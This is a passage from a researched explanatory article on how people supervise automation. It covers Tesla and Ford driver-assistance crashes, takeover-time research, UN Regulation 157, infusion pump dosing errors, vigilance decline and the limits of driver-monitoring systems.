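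Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A warning just before a crash gives a driver who has been relying on the car too little time to take over.

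Tesla began to develop an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it didn't know when Tesla had released the improvement or which cars had it. Tesla has also announced a change it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, the company claims this eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras, and the agency has asked for the test results.

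In another letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for someone looking away from the screen. There may have been a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, as Therac-25 operators learned to ignore the machine's treatment pauses and cryptic error messages. NHTSA also asks for any studies Tesla did of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

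Deciding when to alert the driver poses the same difficulty. Suppose the software scores each camera image for how badly fog or glare has degraded it, and alerts the driver when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla how its efforts to reduce false detections and needless braking affected the number of real problems the software missed.

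The picture of the road on the car's screen may not help much either. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of its owner's manual, warns that the picture may not show everything the system takes into account. So a driver who sees a lorry on the road but not on the screen can't tell whether the software has missed it or just not drawn it.

NHTSA's documents set out concerns and an alleged defect, and Digital Trends (2026) still described the investigation as under way in October. The agency lacked the mileage data needed to compare FSD with human drivers in fog or sunlight, so the nine crashes don't show that FSD is worse. But it believes limitations in Tesla's records may have led to under-reporting. The case against the warnings is stronger than any claim about crash rates because it rests on what the cars did in the crashes investigators have examined.

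### Product names and drivers' beliefs

Drivers start to form a mental model of a system before getting into the car, partly from its name. In 2019 the insurers' research body IIHS surveyed about 2,000 American drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without telling them who made each one. Nearly half thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". A third or fewer thought so for each of the other names, including "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. The names therefore led some people to overestimate what a system could do and others to underestimate it.

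The survey measured first impressions, and owners may correct them with experience. An experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety came closer to real use because two groups of people drove the same car. Before the drive, researchers told one group about the abilities of a system called "AutonoDrive" and the other about the limitations of "DriveAssist". The "AutonoDrive" group was more likely to overestimate the system. Because the researchers changed both the name and the explanation, the result doesn't show how much the name alone contributed.

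IIHS also tested how well people understood the display in a Mercedes with driver assistance. Volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat, and half of them first had a short introduction to the display's symbols. Most people could tell when the car had adjusted its speed. Most of those who had no introduction struggled to explain why the car had not detected a vehicle far ahead, or why its steering assistance was inactive. The second misunderstanding put Anna in danger. The volunteers did not have to drive while they watched, so real drivers might notice even less.

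In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one post, Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When someone asked whether they could text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla says on its website that FSD "Drives for You" and adds in a footnote in smaller print that the driver must supervise. The agency also asks for any research Tesla has on what customers believe about FSD in poor visibility. It has not concluded that these statements caused any of the crashes, which would be hard to prove without knowing what each driver had read.

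Digital Trends reports that Tesla offered to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called the existing name misleading. Based on the surveys, the new name should give buyers a more accurate first impression, but it seems less likely to change the habits of people who have used the system for months.

### Wrong numbers on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug to a patient at a rate that a nurse enters. The pump can run exactly as its screen shows and still deliver a dangerous dose, because it has no independent information about what the doctor ordered or, often, about what is in the drug container.

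In 2003 Kim Vicente and colleagues described the death of a young woman who received morphine through a pump after a caesarean. The order was for doses of 2 mg. The usual cassette, with 1 mg of morphine in each millilitre, was unavailable, so the nurse used one with 5 mg per millilitre. The evidence was consistent with someone having entered the usual concentration. To deliver 2 mg, the pump would then have calculated

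2 mg ÷ 1 mg/ml = 2 ml

But 2 ml from the stronger cassette contained 10 mg, five times the intended dose. The screen would still have shown 2 mg each time, and the pump's four-hour limit would have allowed five times the intended total.

Confusing units can be just as dangerous. In 2006, a chemotherapy pump at a cancer centre in Edmonton, Canada, was supposed to deliver 28.8 ml every 24 hours, or 1.2 ml an hour. The drug's label showed both numbers, and the pump accepted either. The nurses programmed it to deliver 28.8 ml an hour. The patient received a four-day dose in four hours and later died.

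On some pumps, the keypad's decimal point works only for numbers below 100. If the pump ignores the point without warning, a nurse who types 100.5 gets 1005. This is a small example of mode confusion, since the same key works for some numbers and not for others. Harold Thimbleby and Paul Cairns calculated that better handling of such mistakes could halve the number of tenfold errors. Their figure is based on assumptions about how people mistype, not on counts of errors in hospitals.

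The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The causes included software faults, mechanical failures and confusing screens, some of which did not make clear whether a nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The total doesn't show how often pumps caused harm or what share of the problems came from the interface. The agency responded to the reports by asking manufacturers for more evidence about their pumps, including tests with the people who would use them.

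Redesigned interfaces have done well in laboratory tests. Researchers in Toronto reorganised the screens of a morphine pump to lead the user through the steps in order and label each value clearly. People programmed it faster and made fewer errors, including fewer with the drug concentration. In another experiment, Patrick Oladimeji and colleagues compared a numeric keypad with buttons that raise or lower the number on the screen. People using the keypad mostly looked at the keys, while those using the buttons watched the number change and caught more of their own mistakes. Both experiments were small and measured programming errors, not harm to patients.

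Many hospitals now use "smart" pumps, which compare each entry with a stored list of safe doses. They can stop a nurse from entering ten times the normal rate, but in an early controlled trial they did not measurably reduce serious medication errors. Nurses often bypassed the list or overrode its warnings. A list of safe doses wouldn't have caught the morphine error, because the dose on the screen was normal. A pump that read the concentration from a barcode on the cassette could have caught it if the label was right.

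## Handing the driving back to a person

When a car hands back control on a motorway, the driver has to work out what is going on while the car keeps moving, whereas a nurse programming an infusion pump can usually stop to check the screen. Level 3 cars are designed to hand back control in this way, and the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, list tunnels, road works, merging lanes, bad weather and nightfall among the ordinary conditions that lead to these requests.

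### From the request to steady control

Suppose Omar is reading on his phone while his car drives itself along a motorway, and the lane ahead is closed. The takeover goes through these steps:

1. The software detects that the car is about to reach a limit.
2. The car issues a takeover request, with a sound and a message on the display.
3. Omar notices the request and looks up.
4. He puts down the phone, takes hold of the wheel and moves his foot to the pedals.
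5. He works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and what the problem is.
6. He decides whether to brake, change lanes or both.
7. He acts.
8. He corrects his speed and steering until he is driving steadily.

Drivers often overlap these steps, and Omar could easily start steering before he has checked his mirrors. Most research measures "takeover time", the time from the request, or the event that requires a takeover, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. It excludes any further time the driver needs to gain steady control, and it can end before the driver understands the scene.

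Omar can have his hands on the wheel early because it is always in the same place and he doesn't need to know anything about the traffic to reach for it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between traffic situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer because Omar has to gather information from several places. He can see a car in the next lane with a glance in the mirror, but he needs a longer look, or a second one, to judge how fast it is approaching.

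The simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found a similar division. Drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched the driving mode sooner. How soon they first took deliberate control of the car depended more on their spare mental capacity, and those with less took longer.

### Air France 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a quick takeover can go when the person doesn't understand the situation. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising over the Atlantic at night, when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it could not work with inconsistent speed readings. The captain was on a rest break, and the two other pilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

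The aircraft was flying level and its engines were working normally. The blockage lasted less than a minute, and the pilots could have waited it out by holding a normal nose angle and engine power. The pilot flying took the controls within seconds, but he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up.

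An automatic voice repeated the word "stall" for nearly a minute, and neither pilot mentioned it. Then the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he couldn't work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

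French investigators concluded that the crew never recognised the stall, and pointed to the pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. The pilot did well by the usual measure, takeover time, but his fast reaction turned a brief instrument fault into a disaster. A driver has far less time than these pilots had, but a car can normally stop if nobody is ready to drive it.

### How long drivers take

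*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times in cars. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average times, each from one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table gives the differences the analysis found when experimenters changed one condition and kept the rest the same.

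| Condition | Compared with | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 seconds longer |
| A visual task with the hands free | No other task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover | First takeover | 1.00 second shorter |
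| Request by sound or vibration | Request by a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device also looks smaller in Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between the studies. In that model, holding a device adds about half a second to a typical takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

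Across all the studies, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average to take over in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A longer takeover is often better, because drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A very short one may mean that the driver had to swerve. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to make sure drivers have enough time instead of trying to make them take over faster.

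Experiments without an emergency show how long some drivers take to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) adds that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and varied more. The slowest drivers could presumably have been quicker in an emergency. But a car designed to give everyone only a few seconds, because people respond that quickly in emergency experiments, would rush many drivers for no reason.

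An average takeover time is also a poor guide to who will crash. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, and a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all. In some experiments, people never reacted before the simulated collision, so they had no takeover time and did not count towards the average. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time limit.

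Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. A simulator has only the traffic that somebody has programmed, and people may respond more slowly in it because nobody can get hurt. Other features of the experiments make people respond faster, since participants usually know that a takeover request is coming and many go through several in one session, whereas a car owner might not have had one for weeks. Response times measured in simulators may therefore be too long or too short, though comparisons, such as between holding a phone and not holding one, are probably more reliable.

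Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded in real cars. Ordinary owners may be slower, because these drivers were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road.

### Takeovers on real roads

The best evidence on the gap between acting and understanding comes from a study on a public road in Gothenburg, Sweden. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) had 30 Volvo employees use a car that seemed to drive itself while a researcher drove it from the back seat with hidden controls. The participants could read or use their phones. Each received four takeover requests and had six seconds to switch off the automation by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel.

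At the moment of the request, 37% of the drivers' gaze was on the road. One second later this had fallen to 8%, because most of them had looked down at the message on the instrument display. Their attention to the road took 15 seconds to return to its normal level of about 71%, and by then many had been driving for some time. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), a related paper apparently about the same drives, reports that every driver had switched off the automation within 10 seconds.

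The takeover request itself drew people's eyes away from the road. The display contributed, since it showed one bar counting down the remaining time and another tracking the button press. A message projected onto the windscreen might distract them less. The 15 seconds also don't directly measure understanding. A driver can look at the road without noticing a hazard, and can probably drive competently before their gaze is completely back to normal.

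Bazilinskyy and colleagues also used a hidden driver, with eight professional driving assessors as passengers at a dummy steering wheel in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors mostly kept watching the traffic, although they didn't have to. If ordinary drivers did the same, their takeovers would be safer, but they would gain little from a Level 3 car. The study doesn't settle whether ordinary drivers would, because the participants were experts, used the system only briefly, and had to describe aloud what they saw and thought, which must have kept their minds on the road.

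A much larger set of takeovers comes from Level 2 cars, in which the driver is supposed to be watching throughout. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from the everyday driving of 364 people. They excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the situation was tighter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

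Their measure was the time to collision, which is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*. If the driver slows down at a rate *b* relative to the vehicle ahead, the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + *s b* / *c*²

The time to collision, which is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*, keeps falling until the braking *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. If the gap is 40 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and the driver has to brake at more than 2.5 metres per second squared for it to start rising at once. At 2 metres per second squared, it would fall slightly for about a second and then rise, and the car would stop closing with 15 metres to spare.

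The time to collision can thus fall even when a driver takes over well. Drivers also often took over because the gap was shrinking, and Wang and Zhou could not observe what would have happened without a takeover, so their data don't show that the handoff made things more dangerous. But in 40% of the 323 cases that reviewers classified as a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead, the time to collision fell below two seconds. This is a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking ready after the driver has taken over.

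### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The regulation originally limited speeds to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the proposal to raise the limit to 130 km/h, and the amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Only systems that can change lanes while making a safe stop may operate at the higher speeds.

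Under the regulation, the car must issue a takeover request when it is going to leave its operating domain. If the limit can be predicted, as with a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. The car keeps driving during the request, and may slow down. Within four seconds it must make the request more insistent, for example by vibrating the seat or tugging the belt. If the driver does not take over, the car waits at least 10 seconds, then turns on its hazard lights and begins a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may begin the stop sooner if there is a severe failure.

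UNECE also requires the car to turn off any films or games on its own screens as soon as it issues the request. That should help, but the car can't turn off the phone in Omar's hand, and holding a device is one of the biggest causes of driver delay.

The distances below assume that the car keeps its speed until it starts to brake.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per second | 16.7 m | 36.1 m |
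| Takeover of 3 seconds | 50 m | 108 m |
| The full 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Stopping at 4 metres per second squared | 35 m | 163 m |
| 10 seconds and then stopping | about 200 m | about 520 m |

At 130 km/h, a car that gives its driver the full 10 seconds and then has to stop needs more than half a kilometre's warning of a closed lane. A map or a message from another vehicle can give that much warning, but the car's own sensors may well not. The 10 seconds are useful for predictable limits, but the car must also handle sudden dangers by itself. If a lorry has broken down 150 metres ahead, there is no time to wait for Omar, and the car has to brake or steer round it.

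Ten seconds seems a reasonable limit for most drivers, judging by the Gothenburg results, but too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried takeovers. For them, the regulation sensibly makes the car stop instead of giving up control. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, so it matters that systems that drive at higher speeds can change lanes first.

Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict how long each driver will need to take over in a given situation, then allow that time plus a margin. They warn against making the margin too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. A car could use a camera to detect that Omar is holding a phone and allow him another second or so. Predicting how long he will take to understand the traffic would be much harder, and even an accurate prediction can't give him more time if the car detects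 the problem late.

### Level 3, or no planned handoff

Supporters of Level 3 can point out that it gives people valuable time to read or work and makes clear who is driving. The car remains in charge until the person has taken over, and it must handle the situation if that doesn't happen. Level 2 offers no such guarantee, so the driver may have to intervene without warning, as happened in some of the Tesla crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA is investigating.

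A company can instead avoid planned handoffs by building a car that never needs its passenger to drive, or by keeping the driver responsible throughout. The second approach only partly avoids the handover problem, though FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* presents it as a way around it. It removes the need to call back someone who is reading, but the thousands of takeovers reported by Wang and Zhou happened in cars of this kind, and people who supervise automation for long periods tend to stop paying close attention.

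The safety of a handoff depends on what the car can do if nobody responds. If it can always reach a safe place and stop, a slow driver causes a delay instead of a crash, but a car that can do this is close to not needing a driver. If it can't, the manufacturer is relying on people to understand a traffic situation within seconds, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that of everyone. Level 3 therefore makes most sense in slow traffic, where distances are short and stopping is fairly safe, although that is also where it is least useful to buyers.

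Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in the United States in 2023 on its S-Class and EQS cars. According to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, it was the only certified Level 3 product available to American drivers. It worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year plus the price of the hardware. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class in 2026 and had also ended its contract with the system's lidar supplier.

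BMW is dropping its Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series. Its head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved motorways. Stellantis, whose brands include Fiat, Jeep and Peugeot, announced in February 2025 that its own system was ready, then shelved it. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report from late August, says it never went on sale.

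In April 2026 S&P Global still counted the Mercedes and BMW systems as on the market, though in very limited numbers. Both companies are removing them from their updated models and focusing on Level 2 systems that work on many more roads. Buyers in Europe and the United States will therefore have few or no new Level 3 cars to choose from by the end of the year. The companies give mainly commercial reasons, so the withdrawals are not evidence that drivers handled takeovers badly. But frequent takeover requests did make the product less attractive, and the manufacturer's liability while the system is driving made it more expensive. Mercedes describes its decision as a pause and expects a more useful system in two or three years.

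National rules add to the difficulty. A country that has accepted Regulation 157 must still allow the driving it covers in national law, and S&P Global lists Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have. The United States has never formally prohibited hands-free driving, so companies can sell hands-free Level 2 systems there and leave the driver liable. Mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, although Chinese carmakers have said they intend to pursue Level 3. A driver with both hands on the wheel can't be holding a phone, which should save about a second in a takeover, but may still be watching a film on the car's screen and will need just as long to understand what is happening on the road.

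## People who supervise automation for long periods

A driver in a Level 3 car can read until the car issues a takeover request. Someone using driver assistance may get no request, because software that misreads the road often cannot detect its own mistake. The driver has to notice the mistake, perhaps after months without one. Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists knew that people are bad at this kind of work.

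### Vigilance, complacency and lost practice

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. After the first half hour they missed noticeably more jumps. Psychologists call this vigilance decline, and it affects even people who are trying hard.

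Automation complacency is a separate problem in which the person could notice a failure but is attending to something else. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers three flight tasks to do at once, including supervising an automatic engine monitor. Volunteers whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than those whose automation kept switching between high and low reliability. The complacency disappeared when supervising the engine monitor was the only task. The volunteers had apparently shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which was reasonable as long as the automation worked.

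In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the rare, difficult cases. The machine also takes over the routine work that used to keep operators in practice. Operators usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after having had less practice than before.

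Bainbridge also pointed out that a person can't easily check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. She concluded that the most successful automation, which least often needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training operators.

Whether automation makes work more dangerous overall depends on how much the machine improves and how much worse its supervisor performs.

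### A better machine with a worse supervisor

Suppose Priya, a hospital pharmacist, checks prescriptions that a computer has prepared. The computer gets one in 1,000 wrong, and she misses 10% of its errors. Out of 100,000 prescriptions, the number of errors that reach patients is

100,000 × 1/1,000 × 10% = 10

The hospital then buys a new version that gets only one in 10,000 wrong. Priya checks 100 prescriptions a day, so she used to meet an error about every ten working days and now meets one about every 100. She skims, and misses 70% of the errors:

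100,000 × 1/10,000 × 70% = 7

The software has improved tenfold, but patients are only 30% safer. If the hospital had assumed that Priya would keep missing 10% of errors, it would have expected one error to get through instead of seven.

The new version is still an improvement, though a manager who looked only at Priya's record would conclude that things had got worse. With these numbers, the total could not rise above ten even if she stopped checking. But if she had originally missed only 5%, the old total would have been five, and the better software would have led to more harm. The example is invented, and nobody has measured how fast supervisors' misses rise as cars improve. The crash investigations below show how the misses happen.

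### Mountain View, March 2018

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old man was driving to work on a motorway in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the ten seconds before the crash from data stored in the car. Autopilot was following another vehicle when, about six seconds before the crash, it steered left out of the lane and into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit. Two seconds later it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards the 75 mph that the driver had set. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died.

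The driver did not brake or steer, and his phone records indicated that he was probably playing a game. The collision warning and automatic brakes did not respond because Tesla had not designed them to detect that kind of obstacle.

Autopilot monitored his attention by measuring torque, the small turning force that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. It had warned him three times earlier in the trip. It gave no warning in the last 15 minutes, although it several times went more than ten seconds without detecting his hands. At the time, Tesla allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel in some motorway conditions. In the final minute, the system detected no torque 43% of the time. It detected his hands for the rest of that minute, but that did not show where he was looking.

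The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering error and the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot, and listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also found that the driver would most likely have survived if the crash cushion in front of the barrier had been working. Another car had flattened the cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it.

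### Two Ford crashes in 2024

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways and uses a camera to track their eyes, which should have avoided the main weakness of Autopilot's monitoring. In early 2024, however, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars within eight days of each other, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how the camera system failed to detect each driver's inattention.

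In San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane at night. The driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after these looks he watched the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. At that speed, the car covered more than 50 metres during his longest look at the screen.

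BlueCruise classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It gave an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for hours without an alert, looking away 96% of the time.

Eight days later in Philadelphia, a drunk driver in a Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds. It had also photographed her holding a rectangular object, probably her phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. Each time, the system classified him as looking at the road ahead.

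Ford had also left both drivers to handle the kind of case Bainbridge described. Above 65 mph, its cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this because a distant sign or bridge can look like a stopped car, and braking needlessly on a motorway is dangerous. The choice is defensible, but it made the driver the main protection against stopped cars at those speeds, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention this limitation. The automatic emergency brakes could in principle respond, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect them to recognise a stationary car reliably in such conditions.

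Ford stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns what Ford designed the system to do. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation, because drunk drivers who speed also hit stopped cars when driving without automation. In San Antonio, the Mach-E driver was sober, and the car in front of him had swerved round the stopped vehicle moments earlier.

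### The Tesla recall and the Fairfield crash

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. According to Digital Trends, Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. The over-the-air update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks, and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

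NHTSA opened a recall query four months later because updated cars had crashed and its own tests of them raised doubts. As with Waymo's school-bus update, crashes after a repair don't show that the repair had no effect. Determining that would require comparing the crash rate per mile of Autopilot use before and after the update, adjusted for the kinds of road.

Similar crashes have continued. In June 2024 a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California. The officer, who was directing traffic around a fatal crash, jumped clear. The driver admitted he had been using his phone with the car in self-driving mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024).

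Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Police had closed four lanes with flares and cones after a fatal crash. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

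So far his statement is the only public evidence that FSD was on. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* notes that the highway patrol did not say whether the system had been engaged throughout. The car's data could settle this, as in Katy, where the data showed that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator. FSD and Autopilot are different products, so even confirming his account would not show that the 2023 update had failed.

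If the driver's account is true, the software failed to respond to a marked closure and the monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver. Tesla now monitors drivers mainly with a camera in the cabin. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, camera monitoring does not work in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes. The crash happened just before midnight, so investigators will presumably want to know whether the camera could see his eyes.

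### Measuring attention

Monitoring systems differ in what they measure and in how much inattention they allow. The last column of the table gives the requirements for a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme.

| | Autopilot, 2018 | BlueCruise, hands-free, 2022 models | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Torque on the steering wheel | Direction of the eyes and head | Direction of the eyes and head, and phone use |
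| When it gives an alert | After up to three minutes, in some conditions | After 5 seconds of looking away | After 3 seconds of looking away, or 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| What restarts the count | Turning the wheel very slightly | Looking at the road for 0.2 seconds | Looking at the road for 2 seconds |

Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while watching a film, or watch the road with hands resting too lightly to register. Before a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. A camera comes closer to measuring attention, although people have reportedly fooled Tesla's cameras with plastic doll heads.

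If the driver ignores an alert, most systems escalate. In 2018 Autopilot flashed a message, sounded a warning 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that, then slowed the car to a stop in its lane. BlueCruise adds sounds and vibration before it brakes. Escalation can wake a sleeping driver or stop the car if the driver has collapsed, but it does little to keep a driver who responds promptly from looking away again.

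A lockout disables automation after repeated alerts. Three audible warnings within an hour, for example, disabled Tesla's Autopilot until the driver restarted the car. The prospect of losing a feature they like gives people a reason to keep watching, but a lockout works only if the monitoring system detects their inattention.

In March 2024 the insurers' research body IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards, with 11 of 14 systems rated poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Besides monitoring and alerts, it assessed whether a system locks out inattentive drivers, and whether it works when the driver is unbelted or has switched off automatic emergency braking. The ratings are based on how systems behave in tests and don't measure whether owners pay attention.

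Researchers who record people driving their own cars have generally found that drivers handle phones and screens more, and look away for longer, when driver assistance is on. In a study that the NTSB cites, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel received an initial warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers usually respond to alerts, so monitoring has some effect, but they may learn how to keep the alerts off while carrying on with what they were doing.

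Even a perfect eye tracker would miss some drivers who are not ready to intervene. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track, then let it drive toward an obstacle. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but had not made them understand that they needed to act.

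### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

Driver assistance could still be worth having if it prevented more crashes than inattentive supervision caused, but nobody has convincingly shown that it does. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence of a safety benefit. By contrast, IIHS has found that automatic emergency braking, which helps people while they drive without encouraging them to hand over the driving, roughly halves rear-end crashes.

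It is difficult to fairly compare crash rates with and without driver assistance. People use it mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and the cars that have it tend to be newer, with better lights and brakes. Drivers also often take over just before a collision, so researchers need a rule for counting those crashes. The United States does not require cars to record whether the system was on.

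Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in March 2026 that these systems work "primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", according to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but not finding a benefit doesn't prove there is none. Automatic steering probably keeps some drowsy drivers in their lane, but it may also let others stay asleep until the car meets something it can't handle.

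### Radiologists and endoscopists

Doctors who use AI usually look at the same image the software analyzes, so they can in principle check every answer. They may still give the software's answer too much weight, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

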